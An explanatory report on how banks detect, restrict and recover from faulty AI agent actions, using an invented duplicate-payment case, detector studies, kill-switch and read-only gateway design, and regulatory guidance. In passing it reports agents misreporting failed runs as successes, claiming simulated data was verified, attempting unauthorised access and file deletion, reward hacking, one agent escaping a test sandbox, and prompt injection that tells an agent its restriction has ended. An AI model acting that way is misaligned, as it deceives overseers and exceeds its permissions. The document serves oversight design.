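# Recovering from AI agent failures in financial services: read-only modes, reversals and customer notices

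## What a faulty action is and what recovery involves

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. A chatbot can explain an overdraft fee, but an agent can also look the fee up, conclude that the bank charged it in error, refund it and email the customer. Banks, brokers and payment firms now run such systems, and some of the actions will be wrong, such as refunding the wrong customer, paying a bill twice or changing an address when nobody asked. Recovery is the work a firm does after a wrong action until its customers are in the position they should have been in and the service runs normally again.

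Agents are already common in finance, mostly in fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), a Reuters story published by TechCentral, cited a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported active use of agents, with 23% scaling or transforming and 29% piloting. That figure includes both agents that can move money and agents that only sort documents, and recovery is very different for the two. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, described a fairly safe arrangement at a large international bank in its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026). The bank's agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules, and fraud analysts approve each rule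 before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. If it proposes a bad rule, an analyst rejects it before it takes effect, so no recovery is needed.

### Whose agent it is, and what counts as a fault

A bank's own agent is one that the bank runs. The bank sets its permissions, keeps its logs and can switch it off. An outside agent is one that the customer brings and gives access to the account, such as a personal assistant that pays bills with the customer's login. The bank receives only requests from this agent, made under the customer's authority, and may not know that software is making them. It can refuse the requests or withdraw the access, but it cannot correct the agent's instructions or find out what the agent was trying to do.

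Whether an agent belongs to the bank or to an outside party affects how the bank repairs faulty actions as well as how it stops them. The basic tool for finding wrong actions is reconciliation, which means comparing the agent's record of what it did with the records of the systems it acted on. A bank holds both records for its own agent, but needs the customer or the agent's provider to supply the agent's record when the agent is an outside one.

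The FSB's draft distinguished unauthorised actions, which an agent takes without the required human approval, from erroneous ones, where it makes an incorrect decision. Errors can come from missing information or from reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut that scores well without achieving the goal. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, and some faults appear only in live use. The FSB's final text, published in October, includes an example of an unauthorised action. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

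Whether an agent lacked information or exceeded its permissions hardly matters to a customer who has lost money, but it matters more when the firm decides whether to trust the agent again. An error caused by missing information suggests a specific repair, whereas a breach of permissions casts doubt on everything else the agent did.

### Three kinds of write action

A read action only retrieves information, while a write action changes an account, moves money or sends a message. *AI’s kill switch*, an opinion piece in Gulf News, distinguishes software that checks an invoice from software with authority to pay it, and points out that permission to review invoices need not include permission to change a supplier's bank details. Read actions can also do harm, for example if an agent shows one customer another's records or gives a wrong balance that somebody then relies on. But they leave no entry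 in the accounts to reverse, so recovery mostly concerns write actions, which fall into three kinds according to how far the firm can undo them.

**Deletable actions** have not yet had any effect outside the firm's systems. Examples include a draft email, a payment scheduled for Friday and a batch of payments that the bank has not yet sent. The firm deletes the item without leaving anyone worse off.

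**Compensable actions** have taken effect, but the firm can offset them with a new action, such as a refund, called a compensating action. Both actions stay on record. Banks routinely correct errors this way, posting an opposite entry instead of erasing one that has reached a customer's account. If the account ran short for two hours before the refund, a shop may have declined the customer's card or another bank may have charged a late fee. The refund restores the balance but doesn't fix either of those problems.

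**Irreversible actions** are those the firm cannot cancel on its own. For example, a customer has read the message, a stranger has received someone's personal data, or a payment has become final at another bank and the recipient has withdrawn the cash. The firm can ask for the money back or cover the loss itself, but neither undoes the original action. The FSB warned in its draft that remedying an agent's unauthorised actions "can be difficult or impossible for humans".

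The same action can be deletable at first, then compensable, then irreversible. A payment scheduled for Friday is deletable on Thursday. Once the money reaches another account at the same bank on Friday morning, the payment is compensable. If the recipient empties and closes that account in the afternoon, the payment is for practical purposes irreversible. A firm that notices the fault early can therefore choose from cheaper remedies.

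After stopping the agent, the firm still has to find out which kind of faulty action it is facing. An in-flight action is one that the agent sent before being stopped and whose result is still unknown. As Gulf News points out, halting the agent may not cancel a payment instruction that has reached another system, so the firm has to check whether the payment is pending, is complete or can still be stopped.

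### An invented example: 240 duplicate payments

In this invented example, a bank runs its own payment agent, which takes customers' payment orders and submits them to the bank's payment systems. At 09:00 one morning those systems slow down, and some of the agent's requests time out, meaning that no reply arrives within the permitted wait. The request may have been lost on the way, or the payment may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost.

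Well-built payment software handles this with an idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the receiving system carries it out only once, even if it is sent again. If the payment has already gone through, resending the same request with the same key has no further effect. The agent in the example writes a new request each time, with a slightly different payment note and a new key, so the payment system treats it as a new order and pays again.

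Between 09:00 and 09:40 the agent sends 2,000 payments, of which 240 are duplicates. The duplicates average $150 and total $36,000. They go out by four routes, including ACH, the US network that carries payments between banks in batches.

| Route | Duplicates | Position when the bank finds them |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers between accounts at the same bank | 100 | Compensable: the bank can post opposite entries on both accounts |
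| Batch (ACH) payments | 90 | Deletable while the bank still holds the batch, compensable afterwards |
| Instant payments | 40 | Irreversible by the bank alone once complete |
| Wires | 10 | Irreversible by the bank alone once complete |

For each of the 50 instant payments and wires, the bank can send a recall (a request that the receiving bank return the money), and it then has to wait for an answer.

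The other 1,760 payments are correct, so the bank cannot reverse everything the agent did that morning without leaving those customers with unpaid rent and bills. It has to pick out the 240 by matching every payment to the customer's original order and looking for orders with two payments. Searching for identical requests would not work, because the agent worded each one differently.

### The order of recovery

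Recovery has six steps: notice the fault, restrict the agent, keep the service going, undo the wrong actions, inform the people affected and restart.

In the example, the bank notices the fault when a reconciliation shows more payments than orders, or when a customer calls to ask why the rent went out twice. Each minute before that adds, on average, six more duplicates and $900. The bank then restricts the agent, perhaps to a read-only mode, in which the agent can still retrieve and explain information but the bank's systems refuse every write action. Customers still have bills to pay at 09:41, so a fallback (staff or a simpler system) takes over sending payments. Next, the bank undoes the duplicate payments, route by route. It tells customers what happened and, where rules require it, tells its regulators. Finally, it restarts the agent with the cause repaired.

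The bank has to restrict the agent before undoing its actions, because a payment agent that is still running while staff reverse its duplicates may treat a reversal as a failed payment and send the money again. The later steps can overlap more. If the bank waits until every duplicate is back before it tells anyone, some recipients will notice the extra $150 and return it themselves, and the bank's reversal will then take the money from them a second time.

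On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a comparable sequence. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises their ten voluntary practices, which fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though firms that deploy agents can use them too. Preparation deserves its own stage because a bank needs a fallback in place before an agent fails. Keeping a service running for customers is not one of the five stages, which is unsurprising given the focus on training and evaluation.

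The agencies' definitions fit a bank less well. They count unauthorised financial transactions as examples of a "control incident" only where the agent's action was "uninstructed". If an attacker plants an instruction in a document that the agent reads (prompt injection), the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed and attribute it primarily to something other than the agent. This division makes sense for researchers studying whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, but a bank has to get the customer's money back in both cases.

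### How far regulators have gone

On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a quantitative model, such as a credit score, that is wrong or that staff misuse. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is known as SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to matter most to banking organisations with over $30 billion in assets.

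The new model-risk guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", the OCC explained. The OCC withdrew its older model-risk documents at the same time, including the 2011 guidance, so a bank can no longer cite those as the current standard for its agents. *SR 26-2 lands*, by the vendor Roval AI, quotes the sentence after the exclusion, which most summaries leave out. Under that sentence, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for tools the guidance does not cover. American Banker fairly interprets this as leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

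Including agents in the guidance would have had limited effect, because it sets no enforceable standards. The OCC (2026) stated that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. In KPMG's (2026) reading, criticism follows when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to a breach of law. The agencies also said in April that they planned a request for information on AI models, including agents, which is an early step towards rules but does not commit them to issuing any.

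The FSB's practices are more detailed but have even less legal force. It published a draft on 10 June 2026 and took comments until 22 July. More than 100 organisations and individuals replied, including JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard (FSB, 2026). The final version, published on 15 October, contains 12 practices, four on governance across the organisation and eight on managing AI from selection through to daily use. DIGIT reports that the FSB again described them as voluntary and not as binding international standards. They may still influence how supervisors behave. The law firm Skadden expected this of the draft because it brought together expectations already emerging among the major regulators (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

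The FSB took a stricter position on agents between June and October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now calls more intensive human oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also replaced a suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees" with a warning that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The final report adds, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that what agents do and can do may change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. Last year's tests may therefore no longer be a sound basis for restarting a bank's payment agent.

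Most of these measures aim to prevent or stop a wrong action. The June draft described a kill switch, a control that lets people halt or restrict an automated system. For agents that carry out financial transactions, it also proposed human approval above a certain value, limits on direct access to payment systems, and audit trails. The approval requirement would have done little in the invented case, because the duplicates average $150 and a bank that asked a person to approve every payment of that size would have little use for the agent. Barring the agent from direct access to the payment systems might have helped if the person or program in between checked each request against the customer's order. An audit trail would not have prevented the duplicates, but without one the bank would struggle to identify which 240 of the 2,000 payments to reverse.

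## Noticing the fault and deciding to restrict the agent

How much a bank has to put right depends largely on how long the faulty agent keeps running. A simple formula gives the exposure, meaning the total value of the faulty actions by the time the agent stops:

exposure = faulty actions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to stop) × average value

In the invented example, the agent sends 6 duplicate payments a minute, averaging $150 each, for 40 minutes, so the exposure is 6 × 40 × $150 = $36,000. If the bank notices the fault and stops the agent within 5 minutes, the exposure falls to 6 × 5 × $150 = $4,500. The number of payments the bank cannot reverse on its own also falls, from 50 to about six if the mix of routes stays the same.

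Exposure usually exceeds the final loss because the bank recovers some of the money. The formula also assumes that faulty actions arrive at a steady rate. If the fault is a single mistaken wire of $2 million, even fast detection comes too late, and only a check before sending would help.

Slow faults can cost more than fast ones. If an agent wrongly charged one customer a $5 fee every minute for 90 days, the total would be $648,000, eighteen times the exposure from the duplicate payments, and nearly all of it would build up before anyone noticed. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, called this kind of fault a "quiet disaster." He contrasted it with the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

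### Signals that something is wrong

The simplest triggers are limits on how many actions an agent may take per minute and how much money it may move. They limit the harm from a runaway agent, and the bank can enforce them without knowing what the agent is trying to do. They would probably have missed the duplicates, though. The duplicates raised the agent's rate from 44 payments a minute to 50, which could easily happen on a busy morning, and none of the payments was unusually large.

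Duplicate detection is a closer fit, but it usually relies on the idempotency key, which fails here because the agent rewords each retry. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in agents generally. The bank can instead compare details that the agent has no reason to reword, such as the customer, the recipient and the amount. Some customers pay the same person the same amount twice in a morning, so the check also needs the customer's order number to avoid blocking legitimate payments.

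Reconciliation would find the fault quickly if the bank ran it often enough. Five minutes after the fault began, it would show 250 payments against 220 orders. If the bank reconciled hourly and nobody noticed sooner, the 10:00 run would find 360 duplicates worth $54,000. The bank has to compare orders with the payment system's records, not the agent's log. When a request times out, the log shows a failed payment followed by a successful one, so its total of successful payments matches the orders.

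An agent's own report is generally a poor guide to whether it succeeded. The paper *CURA* (2026) tested a monitor for computer-operating agents on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Of 71 failed runs, 64 ended with the agent reporting success and none with it reporting failure.

Customer complaints arrive late because customers first have to look at their accounts, but they reveal faults that monitors miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people such as engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. People also had a lower false alarm rate, 6.6% against 11.0% for the monitors. If a vendor runs the agent that contacts customers, complaints may go to the vendor instead of the bank. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, recommend a contract that requires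 the vendor to pass on complaints that suggest a problem with the AI.

A second AI model can read the agent's log as the agent works and spot problems that no limit or ledger would show, such as drift away from what the customer asked for. Dubey (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025. It caught every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted content had entered the agent's working material. A current model may well do better.

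Dubey also tested an ordinary program that uses the results from an agent's tools to recompute the total the agent states. It caught 60% of failures, and 96% once it also checked that the agent had made every required tool call. It raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. This is close to reconciliation, and it suggests that a bank should use an ordinary program to compare numbers wherever it can and keep the second model for faults that don't affect the numbers.

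### Why the agent is unlikely to correct itself

A bank might hope that a capable agent will notice its own mistake. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from two public collections. They gave each complete log and a written protocol to a separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude recorded where the fault began, whether anything in the log contradicted it, who noticed it and what happened next.

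The faults began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom usually came much later. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those 68, no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of these, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

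Some agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 runs. A response followed in 34 runs, typically a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the faulty state. Usually the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. In the invented example, the mistaken belief is that the first payment failed. An agent that keeps this belief will pay again however often it replans, so the restriction has to come from outside the agent.

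An AI annotated the runs, and the researchers have not yet measured how far human annotators would agree with it. In 88 runs where humans had already labeled the decisive mistake, the AI placed the start of the fault within one step of that mistake 59% of the time. The tasks were question answering and programming, not finance, and no run changed a shared or outside system. The faulty state that no response removed was therefore a wrong belief or plan inside the system, not money in the wrong account. The study covered only failed runs, and successful runs may also contain contradictory evidence, so a bank can't use the 72% to estimate how many false alarms it would get if it restricted an agent whenever its log contained a contradiction.

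A text search of the raw logs, which did not depend on the AI annotator, showed that the model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A monitor that reads only the agents' messages would miss a fault like this.

### Automatic and human triggers

An automatic trigger acts within seconds at any hour, but it also acts on false alarms. Each needless restriction delays customers' payments and takes up staff time. If there are many false alarms, staff start to ignore the alerts.

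The table shows how often several experimental detectors caught failures and raised false alarms. The studies used different agents and tasks, so only Dubey's statistical monitor and recomputed totals, which he tested on the same runs, can be ranked against each other.

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Second model reading the log (Dubey) | 55% | 5% |
| Statistical monitor trained on healthy runs (Dubey) | 54% | 17% |
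| Recomputed totals (Dubey) | 60% | 0 of 63 healthy runs |
| Alarm based on the agent's behaviour (*CURA*) | 42% | 7% |

When an agent rarely fails, a 5% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks a day and gets 10 wrong. At the rates in the first row, the second model would flag five or six of the faulty tasks and about 500 good ones, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found the same problem in their tests and recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built a monitor that could be used this way. It maps the order in which agents took steps in earlier runs, and it tended to rank a coding agent's failing runs above its successful ones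 after reading only part of each log.

Counting alarms over a few minutes makes them more useful, because a repeating fault produces many in a short time. If the second model caught duplicates at the rate in the table, it would raise about 11 alarms in five ordinary minutes and about 27 during the fault. A bank could reasonably set an automatic trigger between those numbers.

How sure the bank needs to be before restricting the agent depends on the cost of restricting it needlessly and the cost of restricting it late. Suppose a needless restriction costs $2,000 in staff time and late payments, and restricting the agent at minute 5 instead of minute 40 prevents $31,500 in duplicate payments. Restricting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 6%. After a single alarm from the second model, the chance is well below that, so the bank should not restrict the agent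 on that alarm alone. The chance is far above 6% if a reconciliation shows 250 payments for 220 orders, and the bank should let that result trigger the restriction without waiting for a person. If the bank would have recovered half of the money anyway, the threshold rises to about 11%, but both decisions stay the same.

A bank can therefore use two thresholds, a strict one that restricts the agent automatically and a looser one that alerts a person. It can also vary them by type of action. *AgentTether* (2026), a system that supervises agents while they work, is most sensitive to destructive actions and least sensitive to information-gathering, and it chooses the least disruptive response. A bank can likewise slow an agent down or limit it to read-only access before stopping it altogether.

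Thresholds also go out of date. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on one AI model and then used it on another, the monitor raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. A bank that changes the model inside its agent has to recalibrate the thresholds before relying on them.

People are better placed to judge ambiguous cases, but the time they spend checking adds to the detection time in the formula. For the payment agent, half an hour of checking would add $27,000 to the exposure, so a bank would do better to restrict the agent first and investigate afterwards. People may also defer to the system they are checking (automation bias). In a survey of US bankers by the compliance company Wolters Kluwer, 34% chose automation bias as the human factor that posed the greatest risk to AI safety.

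### Who may order a stop

The same survey has given rise to a misleading claim about kill switches. For Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 230 US banking professionals answered the question "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Each could choose one of four answers:

| Area where the bank is least prepared | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
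| Regulatory reporting of AI failures | 38% |
| Kill-switch protocols | 34% |
| Customer remediation | 16% |
| Preparedness for adversarial attacks | 12% |

The first two add up to 72%, which American Banker's headline reported as 72% of banks lacking kill switches and failure reporting, but the survey doesn't show that. A banker who chose regulatory reporting may work at a bank with a well-tested kill switch, and one who chose kill switches may work at a bank that has one but hasn't rehearsed using it. The low figure for customer remediation doesn't show that banks are good at it, because respondents were comparing their weaknesses, not rating each one. Wolters Kluwer suggests that remediation may feel like a more distant problem.

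Duffus and May, of Wolters Kluwer, argue that a kill switch needs a named owner with the authority to take a system offline, conditions that trigger the decision, and someone who will explain the failure to the regulator. They say committees tend to stall when speed matters. Their argument is sound for a fault that costs $900 a minute, but a single owner may be asleep or on a plane. The bank also needs someone on duty at all hours who can restrict the agent without asking permission, under triggers the owner has agreed in advance. Staff who expect blame for every needless restriction will hesitate, and the delay may well cost more than the restriction would have.

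The person who orders the restriction also needs a way to carry it out. Banks often buy their AI from vendors, and Duffus and May warn that a named owner has no real authority if the vendor's contract never granted it. Staff will also hesitate to stop an agent if essential work would stop with it. Meghji told American Banker that taking an agent offline in the middle of payments or fraud screening without a fallback is itself an operational incident.

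The last part of the formula is the number of minutes it takes to stop the agent after the order. OpenAI published one such figure in November 2026, in *Control Room* and *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its Control Room system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each time a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue. The delay occurs because the software stores and reuses recent answers to cope with the volume of requests. If Control Room goes down, the software refuses all requests.

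In the payment example, three or four more duplicates, worth about $525, would go through in 35 seconds. An agent acting at the speed Meghji fears, a thousand actions in 20 seconds, would take 1,750 actions in that time. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice the fault. A stopping mechanism can also fail. In an earlier OpenAI incident, a reviewer acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. Two hours of the payment fault would produce 720 duplicates worth $108,000, so a bank should test its stopping mechanism on the live system and time it.

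## The read-only mode and how it is enforced

A stop order can restrict an agent without switching it off. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for an AI kill switch in September 2026 (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). The kill switches in the FSB's June draft range from complete shutdown to "dynamic or graduated degradation where systems transition from autonomous to human operation".

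The draft does not list the stages in between. The table below gives six settings for an agent that can move money. Its last column applies each one to the payment agent in the invented example, which sends 50 payments a minute, 6 of them duplicates.

| Setting | What the agent can still do | Effect on the duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Full operation | Read and write within its normal limits | 6 a minute |
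| Lower limits | Write, but less often or in smaller amounts | 2 or 3 a minute under a cap of 20 payments |
| Approval of each action | Write once a person agrees | Only those the reviewer misses |
| Proposals only | Draft actions for staff to carry out | Only those staff copy without checking |
| Read-only | Retrieve and explain information | No new ones |
| Off | Nothing | No new ones |

Lower limits slow correct payments as much as faulty ones, so they suit a fault that the bank only suspects. Approving each action takes a lot of staff. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per payment, 50 payments a minute would keep 25 people busy. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB favours high-level oversight of agents in its draft because reviewing every decision does not scale.

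Approval and proposals-only modes look alike to the person clicking the button, but they differ in who holds the write credentials, the digital keys that a payment system checks before it accepts a request. In approval mode, the agent has the credentials, and software blocks each request until a person approves it. If that software has a bug, the agent can pay without approval. In proposals-only mode, a member of staff or a separate program makes the payment because the agent has no credentials.

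A bank can skip rows in the table. The payment agent's fault shows up clearly in a reconciliation, so the bank should go straight to read-only. Switching the agent off makes more sense when reading is itself the danger, for example if an attacker is using the agent to collect customers' data. Some actions should stay off the agent's list even in full operation. La Prensa's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos* reports that the FSB's final report advises banks to prohibit agents from certain actions where necessary, such as those that exceed the bank's risk appetite.

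### Switching to read-only, step by step

A bank can switch an agent to read-only mode quickly only if it has built the switch in advance. Suppose the payment agent reaches the bank's systems through a gateway, a program that passes on or refuses every request the agent makes to a tool, and at 09:40 the bank orders the switch.

The gateway acts first, because its new rule applies from the agent's next request. It should allow only a list of permitted read calls and refuse everything else, including calls it does not recognise. A list of forbidden writes would let through any new payment tool missing from the list. The gateway should also tell the agent why it refused a call, because an agent that gets no reply may assume another timeout and try again, which is how the duplicates began.

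The bank then revokes the agent's write credentials, in case some route to the payment system bypasses the gateway. But many systems issue tokens, temporary credentials that each service can check without contacting the issuer, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires. If the agent had a route around the gateway and a token with 15 minutes left, it could send another 90 duplicates, worth $13,500. The bank therefore needs short-lived tokens, or payment systems that check with the issuer before every write.

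To switch cleanly to read-only mode, the agent needs separate credentials for reading and writing, because revoking a single key would shut it off completely. It also needs credentials that no other program shares, because revoking shared ones would stop those programs too. The FSB's draft includes assigning individual identifiers to agents, and Stephen T, an individual respondent to the consultation, recommended giving each agent a unique identity and an accountable owner.

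An agent can also delegate parts of its task to sub-agents, which may hold their own credentials. The FSB's draft applies the principle of least privilege to both, so each gets only the permissions its task requires. That limits what a forgotten sub-agent can do, but the bank still has to find and restrict it. The bank has to do the same for scheduled jobs. If the payment agent has set a scheduling system to retry 30 failed payments at 10:00, that system will probably send them under its own credentials, even if the bank has restricted the agent's. The bank can find such jobs if every system records which agent created each one.

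Next, the bank freezes the queues of payments that the agent has ordered but the payment systems have not yet sent. Freezing is better than deleting, because most of the queued payments are correct. Suppose the unsent ACH batch contains 700 of the morning's payments, including the 90 duplicates. The bank matches them to customers' orders, removes the 90 and releases the other 610. It has to finish before the network's cut-off time, or the 610 correct payments will be late.

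If replies take two minutes on a slow morning, about 100 payments are still waiting for a reply when the order to switch to read-only mode comes. The bank looks up each of these payments in the payment system's own records.

| What the payment system's record shows | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| The request is waiting and processing has not begun | Cancels it, and passes the order to the fallback if the customer still needs the payment |
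| Money has left one account but not reached the other | Lets the payment complete, and corrects it afterwards if it was a duplicate |
| No trace of the request, or no clear status | Holds the customer's order and checks again before sending anything new |

Staff need to wait before acting on the last row, because a request that has left no trace may still be in transit. If they pay the rent by hand in the meantime, it could be paid twice, which is the fault the bank is trying to stop.

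Finally, the bank tests the restriction by trying to send a small payment to a test account under the agent's identity, first through the gateway and then around it. Both attempts should fail. The bank also records the exact time of the switch to read-only mode, because staff will need it to work out which payments to undo.

### Why a message counts as a write

A payment fault is also a reason to stop an agent from sending email, because people act on what they read and a message cannot be undone once someone has read it. Suppose the payment agent, still treating the first payments as failed, emailed the 240 affected customers and asked them to pay again. If they all did, another $36,000 would leave their accounts. No gateway would stop the payments, because the customers would be making them.

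Messages can also trigger actions by other software or by staff. An email to a supplier may reach an agent that processes invoices, and a note in a staff queue may prompt someone to release a payment. The gateway should therefore block emails, texts and messages to other systems as well as transfers.

In read-only mode, the only messages the agent can still send are answers to questions from logged-in customers, within the same conversation. Its instructions should state that it cannot currently make changes, so that it does not promise a payment that the gateway will refuse. The bank should not rely on this instruction to prevent payments.

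### Why the limit has to sit outside the model

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to instruct it to make no more payments, but this works only if the agent interprets the instruction correctly every time, while still holding the mistaken belief that caused the fault. The payment agent, for example, might treat a retry as finishing an old payment, which the instruction does not obviously forbid.

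If read-only mode is only an instruction to the agent, an attacker who can put text in front of the agent can interfere with it. The attacker can plant a document with an instruction to pay someone, and can add a line saying that the restriction has ended. A gateway checks the payment request against its list and refuses it without reading the document.

The trigger for a restriction has a similar problem. Shankar S, another individual who replied to the FSB, objected that the draft has no test of whether oversight is independent of the system it oversees. In one of the draft's examples, a person steps in when the AI's outputs have a low confidence score. This helps only when the agent is unsure, and the payment agent would probably be confident in its mistake.

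The agent must also be unable to change the gateway. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to CNA. Most bank agents will never attempt anything like this, but an agent that writes code or manages other software may have permission to edit the settings that restrict it. The bank should keep those settings under credentials that no agent holds.

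### Outside limits on 3,505 trading agents

The most detailed public report of such limits in use with real money comes from cryptocurrency trading. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, an event in which 3,505 customers each funded an account, called a vault, that an AI agent traded for up to 21 days. The agents all ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model and traded 12 memecoins, speculative tokens with little purpose beyond trading, for a total volume of about $20 million. Blockchain trades are final, so any check had to come before the trade.

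Owners could not choose individual trades. They could set preferences with sliders and written strategies, pause the agent, withdraw uninvested money, close the vault, or order an emergency sale of its holdings. A paused vault still held its tokens, whose price could keep falling, so pausing was less safe than it would be for a payment agent. Only the emergency sale ended this exposure, at whatever price the market then offered.

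The agent could only ask to buy, ask to sell or do nothing. The account it used could swap tokens but could not withdraw money, change the owner's settings or transfer ownership. Ordinary code then checked that the token was on the permitted list, that the vault held enough money and that the trade stayed within the owner's limits on size and slippage (the gap between the expected price and the actual one). Requests that failed these checks never reached the blockchain. Of those that passed and went forward, 99.9% settled.

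That figure leaves out rejected requests and measures only whether trades went through, not whether they made sense. The strictness of the limits also depended on the owner, because the contract let an owner set the maximum trade size anywhere from 5% to 100% and the slippage tolerance from 0.1% to 50%.

Tests before the launch showed that written instructions were unreliable by comparison. The operator moved one sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph of the agents' instructions to the first, without changing the wording or the model. The share of agents' written reasoning that cited fees rose from 3% to 74%. In another version, owners' high-priority strategies were supposed to override general guidance on how often to trade, but the guidance came first, and 68.6% of the agents' decisions not to trade still resulted from it. Agents could likewise follow other instructions over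 an emergency order that exists only as text.

The checks did not stop the agents from trading the same tokens at the same time. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults (45%) bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents did not communicate, but they read the same market data, and each purchase raised the volume and momentum that the next agent saw. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 occasions on which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes.

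Each of those trades could pass every check, because the checks covered one vault at a time. A bank that runs thousands of agents on one model therefore also needs limits on what they do together, such as a cap on total purchases of one asset per hour. Emergency controls also need to account for combined effects. If 1,500 owners had ordered an emergency sale of FEET at once, they would probably have driven down the price for one another.

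Checks of this kind also miss trades that are valid but poor. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) compares a later fleet of agents with ordinary retail traders on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, over a few days in August 2026. Only 15% of the fleet's active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of the retail accounts. The period is short, and the agents used four to five times as much leverage (borrowed exposure), so the gap may not last.

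The evidence on DX Terminal Pro comes from its operator, which had an interest in showing that its design worked. Outsiders can check the trades and settings on a public blockchain, but the measurements also draw on the operator's internal logs. The event used one model in one small market, and participants knew it was an experiment. The paper's main text gives no figures for how often owners used the pause or how fast it took effect. The paper is good evidence that a firm can keep thousands of agents within hard limits, but weak evidence of how well an emergency switch works.

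### Read-only access for outside agents

In October 2026, customers' own agents were accessing accounts at US banks. According to Gulf News, Reuters confirmed on 22 October that major banks were blocking these agents, following a report by Axios. Some customers had given the agents their banking usernames and passwords. Axios reported that some agents had attempted actions beyond what customers had asked for, but neither report confirmed that any customer had lost money.

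A password is a poor way to give an agent limited access, because whoever logs in with it usually has the customer's full powers. An agent asked only to check a balance can therefore also send a transfer. The bank cannot make that login read-only unless it first recognises that software is using it. Blocking the agent is simpler, but a banking source told Reuters that the activity was not automatically unauthorised if the customer had volunteered the login.

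Citigroup does not let third-party agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions through its digital banking platforms, but it allows limited read-only access through approved open banking providers, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. These providers retrieve a customer's financial information through a controlled connection.

The broker Charles Schwab was blocking unauthorised agents, including Meta's Muse, while developing a connection that would let approved tools look up balances and do research but not move money. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the blocked attempts by major agents numbered in the "tens and twenties" each week.

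Schwab's planned connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. IBTimes UK notes that the read-only limit would come from the permissions Schwab applies, because MCP does not make a connection read-only by itself. A developer can label an MCP tool as read-only, but the label is only a hint under the standard. If the label is wrong, only Schwab's own systems can stop the agent from making a transfer.

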